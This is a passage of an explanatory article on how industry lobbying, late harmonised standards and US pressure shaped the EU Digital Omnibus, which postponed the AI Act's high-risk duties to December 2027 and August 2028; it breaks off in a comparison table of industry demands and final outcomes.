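# Industry lobbying on the EU Digital Omnibus and the delay of the AI Act

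## The AI Act's deadlines and the push for simpler rules

The Digital Omnibus is a package of two legislative proposals that the European Commission, the EU's executive, presented on 19 November 2025 to amend EU laws on artificial intelligence, data protection and cybersecurity. In Brussels, an "omnibus" is a bill that changes several existing laws. The AI omnibus postpones the strictest duties in the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. This omnibus became law as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and has been in force since 27 July 2026. The data omnibus would amend the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and several other laws. It is still going through the legislative process, and the Council, where the governments of the member states vote, agreed its position on 21 October 2026.

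Companies, trade associations and the US government pressed for changes like these for much of 2025, though how much they influenced the result is disputed. Delays to the technical standards that companies wanted for complying with the AI Act also added pressure for change, as did the Commission's earlier promise to cut the cost of EU rules generally.

### High-risk systems and the original timetable

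The AI Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists with examples. The Act bans practices at the top level, such as social scoring. High-risk systems, the next level down, are legal but subject to strict duties, and the dispute over the Omnibus is mostly about them. Makers of limited-risk systems mainly have to be transparent with people, and the Act leaves the large number of remaining systems alone. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, have a separate chapter.

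An AI system can count as high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan or sorting job applications. It can also count as high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device or a toy, that falls under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The Commission gives the example of AI used as a safety component in robot-assisted surgery.

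*AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) places software that ranks job applicants under point 4(a) of Annex III, which makes it subject to all the high-risk duties. The company that builds the software must run a risk-management process (Article 9) and control the quality of its data, including any bias against groups of applicants (Article 10). The software must keep logs, come with usable information for the employer, and allow a person to oversee it (Articles 12 to 14). It must also be accurate, robust and secure against attack (Article 15), and the company must have a quality management system (Article 17). The maker of a surgical robot must meet the same requirements for the robot's AI, in addition to the medical-device rules.

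The legislators staggered the start of these duties. The bans applied from February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models from 2 August 2025. Annex III systems were due to follow on 2 August 2026 and Annex I systems on 2 August 2027. The AI omnibus kept the date for general-purpose models but postponed the high-risk dates to December 2027 for Annex III systems and August 2028 for Annex I systems.

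### Why the standards matter, and why they were late

The high-risk articles are short and general. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. A firm that sells software for ranking job candidates cannot tell from that word how many good candidates the software may wrongly rank low, or how much its error rates may differ between men and women.

Harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request, supply the missing detail. A company that follows them gets a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities start by assuming it complies. The standards are voluntary, but a company that doesn't use them must work out for itself how to satisfy the law and defend its choice to a regulator who may disagree.

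For the AI Act, this work fell to two bodies, CEN and CENELEC. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives the dates. In May 2023 the Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed both that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, and the rest are still under development. Under the original timetable, the Annex III duties would have begun in August 2026 with no harmonised standards in place.

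Part of the delay came from the original schedule. The Commission requested the standards fourteen months before the final text of the Act appeared in July 2024, so the committees began drafting while Parliament and Council were still rewriting the law. The first deadline then left them nine months to work with the finished text. The task was also broad. Nannini and colleagues list seven main standards, on subjects from cybersecurity to bias. In early 2026, only the one on quality management had been through public enquiry, the stage at which outsiders can comment. The other six were working drafts under confidentiality restrictions. By then, CEN and CENELEC had agreed to publish the most delayed drafts directly after a favourable enquiry vote, aiming for the last quarter of 2026.

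The late standards are the strongest argument for a delay, but they don't settle the matter. Nannini and colleagues point out that the Act itself fixes the requirements, and their own paper works out from those articles what a company would have to do. The rules for general-purpose models also started on time without harmonised standards. The European Parliamentary Research Service notes that the Commission has not requested any and points companies to a voluntary code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity. The high-risk rules had no comparable substitute in 2025. Most member states had also yet to make clear which authority would oversee companies, as Kroet and Genovese (2025) reported in *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*.

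### The Draghi report

The economic argument for simpler rules predates 2024, but since then it has been associated mostly with Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and European Central Bank president. In September 2023, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen asked him to report on why Europe was falling behind economically. His two-part report, *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), lists regulation as one cause among many, alongside expensive energy, low spending on research and a single market still divided along national lines. According to the report, US companies receive 61% of global funding for AI start-ups, Chinese companies 17% and EU companies 6%.

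Draghi counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. He complained that EU law tends to prescribe business practices in advance to prevent harms that may never come. As an example, he cited the AI Act's extra duties for general-purpose models above a set threshold of computing power, which some leading models already exceeded. He also criticized the GDPR, both because national authorities apply it unevenly and add their own requirements, known as gold-plating, and because its limits on storing and processing data make it costly to assemble large datasets for training AI. He thought the burden falls most heavily on young firms, because only larger companies, many of them from outside the EU, can afford to comply.

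In the second part of his report, Draghi called the ambitions behind the GDPR and the AI Act praiseworthy in principle but warned that the laws' complexity and overlaps could hurt European AI, according to heise online's *Draghi competition report*. He proposed simpler rules, uniform application of the GDPR and an end to its overlaps with the AI Act, in a passage quoted by the privacy professionals' association IAPP. The report did not call for repeal or even delay. Draghi was blunter in person. The Italian news agency ANSA (2024) quoted him as saying of the two laws, "We are killing our companies".

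To show that EU laws overlap, Draghi's report cited an analysis by BusinessEurope, the employers' federation, which had found duplication across 169 requirements in 13 pieces of law. The report also recommended that committees of "industrial operators" help the Commission judge the impact of some of its draft rules. Companies have since cited the report as an outside authority, although its evidence of overlap came partly from business.

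Draghi went much further a year later, at a Brussels conference hosted by von der Leyen on 16 September 2025. In *Mario Draghi in Brussels*, Draghi (2025) said that the first stages of the AI Act had gone well enough, with no major complications from the bans and clearer responsibilities thanks to the codes of practice and the Commission's guidelines. But he said the high-risk stage should wait "until we better understand the drawbacks". He did not say what the drawbacks might be or mention the missing standards, which later became an official reason for the delay. He also relayed what he described as one of the clearest demands from European companies, "radical simplification" of the GDPR, and cited research that the law had raised the cost of data for EU firms by about 20% compared with US firms.

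In July, before Draghi's speech, the chief executives of more than 40 European companies had asked von der Leyen for a two-year pause to the AI Act. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Draghi calls for pausing EU AI Act, ‘radical simplification’ of GDPR*, wrote that the speech added weight to existing talks on a delay. The Commission opened its call for views on the coming package the same day as the speech, as the law firm Slaughter and May observed, so the speech can hardly have prompted the package.

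### How the report became a programme, and an argument

In January 2025 the European Commission published its competitiveness compass, a five-year plan. The Commission says in *The Draghi report* (2025) that Draghi's recommendations directly inspired 90% of the plan's flagship initiatives. The compass led to a series of omnibus proposals, ten of them in 2025, on subjects from the environment to defence. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (2026), the targets are to cut administrative burdens by 25% for all businesses and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones by 2030.

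The push for simpler rules had other sources besides Draghi. His report refers to the 25% cut, which then applied to reporting obligations, as already announced, and he urged the EU to carry it out in full and to go up to 50% for smaller firms. According to the Jacques Delors Centre, many leaders in von der Leyen's centre-right European People's Party also thought that the regulation of her first term had gone too far. Draghi mainly gave the programme authority, which others could then draw on.

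Industry quickly began citing Draghi. Within weeks of his report, *Draghi’s Competitiveness Report Shows Why the EU Needs a Pro-Innovation Approach* (2024), from the Washington think tank ITIF, used it to argue that the best option would be to rescind the AI Act and start over, which Draghi had not proposed. *Boosting EU Competitiveness*, published on Project DISCO, a technology trade association's blog, cited him on the GDPR and then criticised the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. European companies have used him too. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) named Erik Ekudden, chief technology officer of the telecoms company Ericsson, among the many business leaders who share Draghi's view of regulation. Citing the report lets companies present a request for lighter duties as a call for the Commission to keep a promise, rather than as a plea for their own interests.

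Not everyone agrees that digital rules hold European firms back. *Simplifying EU digital laws for competitiveness* (Marcelin, 2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service, cites the legal scholar Anu Bradford, who noted that Europe had very little technology regulation before 2010, in the years when Google and Meta were founded in the United States. If Europe produced no such companies then, digital regulation can't have been the main obstacle. This is a good argument about the past, but it is weaker evidence on whether the rules of the 2020s hold back firms today. Draghi could accept most of it, since he himself put much of the blame on capital markets and the divided single market.

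### What the savings estimates are worth

The Commission expects the Digital Omnibus to save at least €1 billion a year in administrative costs, or about €5 billion by 2029. It did not carry out a full impact assessment, saying the changes were targeted and technical. The figures come from a staff working document, which the Jacques Delors Centre criticises mainly for adding up savings from a limited number of amendments while leaving out nearly all the costs, such as those to companies of adapting to another set of rules.

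Two of the items show the problem. The AI omnibus proposal would have let companies skip registering systems that they themselves judge to fall outside the high-risk rules. The estimated saving is €100 per company and €148,500 a year in total, which implies fewer than 1,500 companies. The Commission did not subtract any cost to the authorities, which would no longer see those systems in the register. Ending companies' duty to make sure that their staff understand AI accounts for a far larger saving, €222.75 million a year. The Commission and the member states would encourage such training instead, presumably at some cost to themselves.

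*A Digital Omnibus* (Skiotytė and Sadauskaitė, 2026), a study for the European Parliament's internal market committee, is milder in tone but asks for much the same thing: a clearer justification for each major amendment, with savings broken down by type of company. The Commission promises savings of €37.5 billion from the simplification programme as a whole, but *Omnibus to Nowhere* (Vauchez, 2026) objects that nobody has shown how deregulation would produce such gains. The savings may still be real, since a company that no longer has to file a form saves the cost of filing it. But the estimates don't show whether the package is worth having on balance, and they provide very little information about growth, which was Draghi's subject.

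### The two proposals and the path to law

The AI omnibus, COM(2025) 836, deals almost entirely with the AI Act. The Commission proposed that the high-risk duties start once standards are available, or by fixed dates at the latest. It also proposed to extend privileges for small firms to somewhat larger ones and to give its AI Office more supervisory work. The much broader data omnibus, COM(2025) 837, would merge several laws on non-personal data, create a single point for reporting cybersecurity incidents, change the rules on cookie banners and amend the GDPR, partly to make personal data easier to use for AI.

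Both follow the EU's ordinary legislative procedure. The Commission drafts a proposal and sends it to the directly elected European Parliament and to the Council. Each works out its own position and amendments. In Parliament, a committee does this first, and then the full chamber votes. Negotiators from Parliament and the Council then meet behind closed doors, with the Commission present, in talks called a trilogue. If they agree, both institutions vote on the common text, which becomes law after publication in the EU's Official Journal.

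The Commission cannot suspend a law that Parliament and Council have adopted, so the demand for a pause, known as "stop the clock", required a new law. That law had to pass through all these stages before 2 August 2026, when the Annex III duties would otherwise have begun. The AI omnibus entered into force six days before that deadline. The data omnibus had no such deadline, and members of Parliament were still arguing over who should be in charge of it at the end of March 2026, when the trilogue on the AI omnibus was already under way.

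## The 2025 campaign to pause the AI Act

The campaign for a pause followed an earlier one about data. On 19 September 2024, less than two weeks after the Draghi report, a group including Meta and Spotify published an open letter attacking the EU's "fragmented and inconsistent" decisions on privacy and AI, according to AFP's *Spotify, Meta and others blast EU’s decision-making on AI and data privacy* (2024). In the letter, *Europe needs regulatory certainty on AI* (2024), the signatories complained that privacy regulators had left companies unsure which data they could use to train AI models, and asked for quick and consistent decisions. They did not mention the AI Act or ask for it to be delayed.

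Meta coordinated this campaign, known as "EU needs AI", according to *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026). LobbyControl, a German group that campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, wrote the study with its Brussels counterpart, Corporate Europe Observatory. By their count, at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received money from it or partnered closely with it, so they call the campaign deceptive. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, signed openly alongside the heads of European companies such as Ericsson and SAP, but readers could not tell from the list which other signatories had ties to Meta.

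### Poland's proposal to stop the clock

The idea of a pause reached the Council in the spring of 2025, during Poland's presidency. On 10 April the Polish government hosted a roundtable on simpler digital rules with the Commission and 13 industry organisations, including BusinessEurope and the American Chamber of Commerce to the EU. The Council of the European Union's *Outcomes of the discussions on simplification activities in the digital field* (2025), a note by Polish officials dated 2 June, lists the ideas that stakeholders had raised most often. One was to delay technology laws whose standards were not ready, such as the AI Act, using the stop-the-clock mechanism that the EU had already applied to corporate sustainability rules. Poland had also collected written contributions, so the note does not show who first suggested this.

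Ministers discussed the idea on 6 June and disagreed about how far to go. Andrews's *Support for AI Act pause grows but parameters still unclear* reported that the Czech deputy minister wanted two more years for every part of the Act not yet in force. Spain's minister supported simpler rules but not a pause, saying, "It's not about stopping any clock, it's about synchronizing our clocks". Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, said the EU should not rule out postponing some parts of the Act if standards and guidelines were late. She also complained that the debate had already made companies less willing to engage with the process.

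*EU AI models rules should be delayed if code not ready* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that Poland's deputy digital minister, Dariusz Standerski, favoured a delay only if the tools for compliance were missing when the duties began. A weakness of this approach is that companies help to write the standards and could put off the work to obtain a delay. Standerski acknowledged that some people expected such a condition never to be met. He said others thought a fixed six-month delay would change nothing, because everyone would be in the same situation when it ended.

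The US Chamber of Commerce, a large business lobby, backed the Polish idea on the day of the ministers' meeting. Two of its directors, Helzer and Torres (2025), wrote that the Commission's AI Office was not fully operational and that national authorities were underdeveloped. They wrote that compliance would initially cost a small maker of high-risk systems €300,000 to €400,000, plus €29,277 a year per system, and attributed the figures to the EU's own impact assessment. They also objected that the heaviest duties fall on general-purpose models, most of which come from American companies.

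Their evidence that Europe is falling behind is weaker. They compare the 13.5% of EU enterprises that used AI in 2024 with the 98% of US small businesses that use "at least one AI-enabled tool", a much broader category.

### Two letters from business

On 26 June, as heads of government met in Brussels, CCIA Europe urged them to tell the Commission to pause the AI Act until the missing standards were ready. CCIA Europe is the Brussels arm of an American trade association whose members include Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, had just called for a pause too.

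Kristersson's remarks inspired Johannes Schildt, founder of the Swedish health company Kry, to draft a letter within days, according to Sifted's *Startups and VCs call on EU to pause AI Act rollout* (2025). Nearly 30 founders, executives and investors signed it, including a cofounder of the Swedish AI company Lovable. The letter, published on 30 June, called for a pause until the law was clear, according to MLex's *European CEOs call to pause EU AI Act* (2025). Julia Elf, who cofounded Schildt's next company, told Sifted that the biggest firms would probably be fine because they can afford lawyers. She expected start-ups to suffer, leaving the market less innovative and more concentrated.

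The best-known letter, dated 3 July, came from the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition led by the American venture capital firm General Catalyst, and was addressed to von der Leyen and three other members of the Commission. The signatories asked for a two-year "clock-stop" on the high-risk rules, due in August 2026, and the rules for general-purpose models, due 30 days after the letter. They wanted to give companies time to implement the rules reasonably and the EU time to simplify them further.

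The request on general-purpose models came too late to be met by a new law. Standerski had conceded in June that the Commission would not make its legislative proposal until the last quarter of the year. At best, he suggested, the Commission could informally agree not to take member states to court for failing to apply the rules on time.

News reports give different numbers of signatories to the letter. SiliconANGLE's *Europe’s biggest companies call for two-year pause on EU’s landmark AI Act* (2025) counted 44 companies, The Sun Malaysia's *European companies urge EU to delay AI rules* counted 46 executives, and RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* listed 50 names. A year later the letter's page listed 58, so the list seems to have grown. Six of the 58 signed for trade associations or for the initiative, and the others signed for companies such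 as Airbus, ASML, BNP Paribas, Mercedes-Benz and the French AI developer Mistral.

*Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) named Siemens as a signatory, but the signatory was Siemens Energy, a separate company. According to Techzine's *CEOs of Siemens and SAP*, Siemens chief executive Roland Busch had refused to sign because he thought the request did not go far enough.

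Meta, Google and Microsoft are not among the signatories of the July letter. Only three people signed both this letter and Meta's 2024 letter: Maurice Lévy of the advertising group Publicis and the chief executives of Mirakl and Photoroom. The July letter therefore seems unlikely to have been a continuation of Meta's campaign, although a pause for general-purpose models would have helped American developers as well as Mistral.

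### The Commission's refusal

The Commission turned the request down the next day. "There is no grace period. There is no pause," its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters, according to Reuters' *Artificial intelligence rules to go ahead, no pause, EU Commission says* (2025). Regnier explained that the Act itself sets the deadlines.

That was legally correct, but it did not rule out a proposal to change the law. IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline* reported that the Commission was still considering whether to delay the code of practice for general-purpose models until the end of 2025. Another spokesperson said that "all options remain open" for the coming omnibus. Kai Zenner, head of staff to the German MEP Axel Voss, had told Andrews in June that the Commission was "heavily divided", with camps fighting each other. Voss and others had warned during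 the original negotiations that the deadlines were too short, but Zenner thought it would be even worse for the EU to seem to give up its plans at the first opposition.

On 9 July, 52 experts, academics and organisations, including EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, wrote to the Commission to oppose any attempt to delay or reopen the Act (EDRi, *Open letter*, 2025). The Irish MEP Michael McNamara found a delay acceptable but worried that a long one would take away the momentum the law needed to work.

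Pressure for a pause continued within the Council after the refusal. Denmark took over the presidency in July. On 10 October its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, called a pause legitimate and welcome because the standards were late, according to Agence Europe's *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*.

### The case for a delay and the requests of autumn 2025

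By then the Commission was collecting comments on the omnibus, and industry used them to make its case in more detail. Its strongest argument was about timing. The European AI Forum, an industry association, wrote in its *Digital Omnibus Simplification Package* (2025) that companies need at least 12 months to put the standards into practice. Even if the standards had appeared in the first half of 2026, companies would have had only a couple of months before the high-risk duties were due to begin in August.

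A start-up that began before the standards arrived would have had to base its risk management and testing on the Act's general wording, and might have had to redo the work afterwards. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026) adds that guidance was still pending and several member states were still setting up their authorities, and concludes that compliance was therefore not realistically possible. DIGITALEUROPE is a trade association whose members include the large American technology companies.

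This is a good argument for delaying the high-risk rules until some time after the standards are ready. It is a much weaker argument for pausing the rules for general-purpose models, which have no harmonised standards to wait for, and it gives no reason to change what the Act requires. Industry's requests differed on these points. The table includes three requests from the consultation, by CCIA Europe, DIGITALEUROPE and Meta, as quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026). It also includes one from *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* (2025). The paper, which is in the German parliament's lobby register, said that key standards were unlikely to be finished before December 2026.

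| Request | Rules to delay | Length of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Champions Initiative, July 2025 | High-risk systems and general-purpose models | Two years |
| CCIA Europe's consultation response | The AI Act generally | At least 12 months after guidance, codes of practice or standards are available |
| DIGITALEUROPE's consultation response | High-risk systems | At least 12 months after publication of the standards |
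| Meta's consultation response | The AI Act generally, including enforcement | No end date; a pause to allow "meaningful reforms" |
| EAIF | The AI Act's timeline | At least 12 to 24 months |
| *Position Paper on the Call for Evidence on the Digital Omnibus* | High-risk systems | At least 24 months |

DIGITALEUROPE's request in the consultation most closely matches the argument about standards. CCIA Europe applied the same reasoning to the whole Act and called the delay "the first priority". Meta instead wanted the Act paused while legislators rewrote it, and its submission of 14 October 2025 called the omnibus a "once in a generation opportunity".

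Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl object that delay is a familiar lobbying tactic that gives companies more time to weaken a law while risky systems stay on the market without safeguards. The civil liberties group Liberties urged the Commission to reject any pause "out of hand" in *Digital Omnibus Simplification Must Not Be Tool for Deregulation* (2025). Meta's wording and the hope for "further simplification" in the July letter support the groups' suspicion. But even if some companies had bad motives, the standards were still missing, and a start-up with nothing to gain from a weaker law would still have had trouble complying in August 2026.

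### Pressure from Washington

The US government had been attacking EU technology rules since early 2025. In February, Vice President JD Vance criticised "excessive" European regulation. By March the Trump administration had made clear that it saw the AI Act as anti-innovation and anti-American, according to Fortune (2025). That month, current and former EU lawmakers wrote to Virkkunen to complain that the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose models presented some of the Act's mandatory tests as voluntary, including those for discrimination and disinformation. In July, SiliconANGLE reported that the US government also backed a pause.

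LobbyControl reports that Meta's senior lobbyist, Joel Kaplan, said at the Munich Security Conference in February that the company would turn to Trump whenever it felt that EU regulation discriminated against it. A week later, Zuckerberg lobbied US senators to push back against laws such as the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online content.

On 25 August 2025, Trump threatened additional tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes and rules he said discriminated against American technology companies. The Commission replied that the EU had a sovereign right to regulate its own market and that its digital rules were not negotiable.

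LobbyControl doubts that the Commission has kept to this. It points to a "dialogue" that it says would give Washington a say in how the EU applies its technology rules in return for lower tariffs. It also says that von der Leyen stepped in to postpone a €1 billion fine for Google in March 2026, reportedly to avoid American retaliation. But that fine was for breaking the Digital Markets Act, and Trump's August threat was about digital taxes and the rules for online services and markets, so neither shows that American pressure moved the dates for high-risk AI. The governments that openly argued in June for a delay, such as Poland and Czechia, also had their own reason to want one, because the standards were late.

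### What the spending figures can and cannot show

Companies and trade associations that lobby the EU institutions report their yearly lobbying budgets in the transparency register. From these, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl calculated that the digital industry spent €97 million on lobbying in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, about a third more than in 2023. The ten largest spenders accounted for €49 million of the 2025 total.

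In June 2026 LobbyControl put lobbying spending by the largest spenders in the technology sector at €73 million a year. This is lower than the €151 million for the whole digital industry because it covers only the 23 companies and associations that each declare at least €1 million. Several of the largest budgets had grown over the previous year. Amazon's rose by €2 million to €9 million, and Apple's by €1 million to €8 million. Meta declares at least €10 million, more than any other technology company.

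Companies do not break down their lobbying budgets by individual law, so even an accurate total would not show how much they spent on the campaign for a pause. Meta's €10 million covers lobbying on privacy, competition and online content as well as AI. Companies also calculate the figures themselves and report them in ranges, such as €300,000 to €399,999. LobbyControl generally uses the lower end of each range. Registration is voluntary, and companies are not fined for false entries. Since September 2021, think tanks that register as non-commercial have not had to report a lobbying budget, so the totals can miss some of what technology companies spend on influence.

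Some entries in the EU lobbying register look doubtful. ASD, the European aerospace and defence association, signed the July letter. It declares 2.25 full-time lobbyists and a budget of €300,000 to €399,999, yet it holds 14 access passes to the European Parliament. In 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained to the register's staff about suspicious entries across all industries, which led to corrections worth €47.7 million.

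Most of the corrections lowered the reported totals, although LobbyControl thinks under-reporting is a significant problem. Lobbyists added only €2.45 million that they had left out, but cut €23.1 million from other entries. Another €22.2 million disappeared when entries left the register. The upward trend is probably real, since several large companies report steep increases, but the exact totals are unreliable.

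### Meetings and reality checks

In 2025 commissioners' closest staff met companies more often than in any year since records began in 2014, according to figures from the news service Table.Media that LobbyControl cites. Companies accounted for 40% of all the staff's meetings and business associations for 29%. The share of non-governmental organisations fell to 16%, from 22% under von der Leyen's first Commission. These figures cover meetings on all subjects, not only AI.

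Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl counted 38 meetings between Meta and far-right members of the European Parliament from the 2024 election to January 2026, compared with one in the whole previous term. The omnibus was a main topic.

The clearest link between access and the omnibus is the Commission's reality checks, workshops in which invited participants describe how existing rules work in practice. The Commission held five while preparing the package. LobbyControl counted 138 participants, of which 114 were companies and nine were civil society organisations. The Commission had good reason to ask companies, which know best what compliance costs them. But at most nine organisations were there to explain what job applicants and patients, whom the high-risk rules are meant to protect, might lose from a delay.

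## How the high-risk rules were delayed

Drafts of the Digital Omnibus that leaked in early November 2025 seemed to omit the delay industry had asked for. Table.Media's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) reported on 10 November that the Commission would merge data laws but leave the AI Act's dates unchanged. *LEAKED* (2025), a summary from the same day by the law firm CMS, listed a one-year grace period for machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, but no general delay for high-risk systems.

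Other accounts of the leak suggested that a delay was possible. The Swiss legal site datenrecht.ch mentioned a "possible adjustment" of the deadlines to allow for late standards and national authorities. A Financial Times report, published in The Irish Times as *EU set to water down landmark AI Act* (2025), said the Commission was considering a one-year grace period for companies that broke the rules on the riskiest uses. A spokesperson confirmed that officials were still discussing delays to "targeted parts" of the Act. The Commission therefore probably settled the new high-risk dates in the last two weeks before it presented the package on 19 November. In the same report, a senior EU official said the EU had been "engaging" with the Trump administration on changes to the Act.

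The leak also gave opponents time to organise. On 11 November, 127 civil society organisations and trade unions published a joint letter against the package, according to Agence Europe's *127 organisations denounce “biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history”*. A later copy, EDRi's *The EU must uphold hard-won protections for digital human rights* (2025), lists 133 signatories, including Amnesty International, the Austrian Trade Union Federation and the European Public Service Union. The signatories asked the Commission to stop reopening the AI Act, the GDPR and other digital laws, and to enforce the existing rules instead.

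The letter's most specific objection on the AI Act was to dropping a registration requirement. A provider (the company that develops an AI system) can decide that a system is not high-risk even though its use is listed in Annex III, for instance because it only does preparatory work. The high-risk duties then no longer apply, but the Act required the company to enter the system in a public EU database. The letter warned that without this requirement, companies could exempt themselves without the public or the authorities knowing.

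### A start date that could move

The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, proposed on 19 November 2025, would delay the high-risk duties and tie their start to a Commission decision confirming that companies had enough help to comply, such as harmonised standards, common specifications (technical rules that the Commission can adopt when standards are missing) or guidelines. The duties would begin six months after the decision for Annex III systems and twelve months after it for Annex I systems. Without a decision, they would still begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems.

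For example, if the Commission had confirmed on 1 January 2027 that the standards were ready, makers of hiring software would have had to comply from July 2027 and makers of surgical robots from January 2028. A decision after 2 June 2027 would not have changed the deadline for hiring software, because the final date would have come first.

This mechanism fitted the argument about missing standards better than a fixed pause, since it tied the start of the duties to the availability of tools for meeting them. But the Commission could have treated its own guidelines as sufficient and started the countdown without any standards, or it could have waited for the last standard. A company planning a product for the autumn of 2027 therefore could not have known whether the rules would apply to it.

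The Commission justified the lack of an impact assessment by writing that its technical amendments left "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested". AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, rejected this and accused the Commission of using a procedure meant for minor corrections to make far-reaching changes. AK Europa was right at least about the start date. The Commission proposed a movable date, but a fixed date was also an option, with different consequences, and Parliament and Council later chose it.

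### From two mandates to one law

By late February, 21 member states had sent in drafting suggestions and comments on the Council presidency's second compromise text of the proposal (Council of the EU, 2026). The Council adopted its negotiating mandate on 13 March, and Parliament's committees for the internal market and civil liberties adopted a joint report five days later (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The full Parliament approved its mandate later that month, and the trilogue began.

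The talks failed in late April over AI in regulated products, about three months before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers clinch provisional deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). The European Parliament approved the text on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. The Council approved it on 29 June, and the law appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July.

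The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) drops the movable start date and keeps only the two final dates. Annex III systems get 16 more months than originally planned, and Annex I systems get 12. The fixed dates let companies plan, but they also give companies the longest delay that the Commission's mechanism would have allowed, even if the remaining standards are ready well before then.

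For some systems the delay is indefinite. High-risk duties apply to a system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the start date. The law also lets a company that has sold one unit of a given type and model keep selling identical units under the same exemption. Under the original timetable, hiring software launched in November 2027 would have had to meet all the high-risk requirements. Now its maker can sell it unchanged for years without meeting them, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. The exemption matters less for products that are redesigned often, as AI software tends to be. The Commission's proposal contained the same provision on identical units, which deserved more attention than it got.

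In several other places, Parliament and the Council made the text stricter than the Commission's version. They kept the register. They also cut the grace period for marking AI-generated content to four months, from one year in the leaked draft and six months in the proposal, so generators already on the market before August 2026 have had to comply since 2 December 2026. On the same date, a ban that the Commission had not proposed took effect on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent.

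The legislators also gave the AI Office explicit powers to inspect company premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. The Commission had wanted to define the Office's powers later, in separate rules.

The final law partly keeps companies' duty to train staff in AI, which the Commission had wanted to end. Companies must still take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they need not guarantee any particular level. Ending the duty accounted for a large part of the €297 million to €433 million that the Commission estimated the whole AI omnibus would save, so the full saving can no longer be expected.

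### The machinery exemption

The final text moves the Machinery Regulation from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, the largest change that Parliament and Council added in industry's favour. Both sections list product safety laws. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to products covered by Section A laws, alongside the product's own safety law. For products covered by Section B laws, hardly any of the AI Act applies directly, and the EU instead writes equivalent AI requirements into the product's own law.

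A manufacturer of an industrial robot whose AI stops the arm when a worker comes too close will therefore look only to the Machinery Regulation for its duties. The Commission has yet to write those duties, which must reflect the AI Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, human oversight and accident reporting, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The law requires the Commission to keep the protection consistent. The change is usually called an "exemption", which is accurate only if the new rules are weaker than the ones they replace.

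Two related changes, neither of them in the original proposal, help makers of other products. AI that only improves convenience or performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger people. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where product laws on the first list already offer equal protection, so manufacturers can skip the matching requirement in the AI Act.

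Siemens, a German company that makes factory automation equipment, had an interest in the machinery exemption. Its chief executive had already found the pause requested in July 2025 too modest. The Commission's appointment of Siemens chair Jim Hagemann Snabe as an adviser then caused a dispute.

The appointment gave Siemens a link to the Commission, but it is weak evidence of how the machinery exemption came about. The Commission's proposal did not change how the Act treated machinery. The change came during negotiations between Parliament and Council, so it would be more useful to know whom companies lobbied there. However, the Commission does sit in on trilogues, and it will now write the machinery rules. An adviser with ties to a manufacturer could have more influence while those rules are being written than in 2025.

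### Comparing demands with results

In January 2026, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published the best-known attempt to trace lobbying in the Digital Omnibus. They compared eight of the Commission's proposed changes, five to data protection and privacy law and three to the AI Act, with quotations from consultation responses, letters and position papers by technology companies and their associations. They linked seven of the changes mainly to lobbying by large technology companies. They thought insurers had been decisive in the eighth, a change to the rules on automated decisions.

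Two of the changes to the AI Act closely match industry requests. Dot Europe, an association that represents large online platforms, had asked that companies not have to register systems they could show to be harmless under Article 6(3), and the Commission proposed exactly that.

The other close match concerns sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity or health. To check whether its hiring software ranks applicants from an ethnic minority too low, a company may need to know which applicants belong to that minority. The AI Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to correct bias, under strict conditions. Google and the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), an American trade association, wanted the permission to cover all AI systems and general-purpose models, and the Commission proposed extending it to both.

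The Commission's proposal on the delay matched industry demands less closely. For Annex III systems, it proposed half the minimum delay that DIGITALEUROPE had asked for. The table traces five of the main issues from the industry's demands to the final law.

| Issue | Industry demand | Commission proposal | Final law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the high-risk delay | Two years (EU AI Champions Initiative); at least 12 months after standards appear (DIGITALEUROPE) | 6 or 12 months after a Commission decision; no later than December 2027 (Annex III) or August 2028 (Annex I) | Fixed dates: December 2027 (Annex III) and August 2028 (Annex I) |
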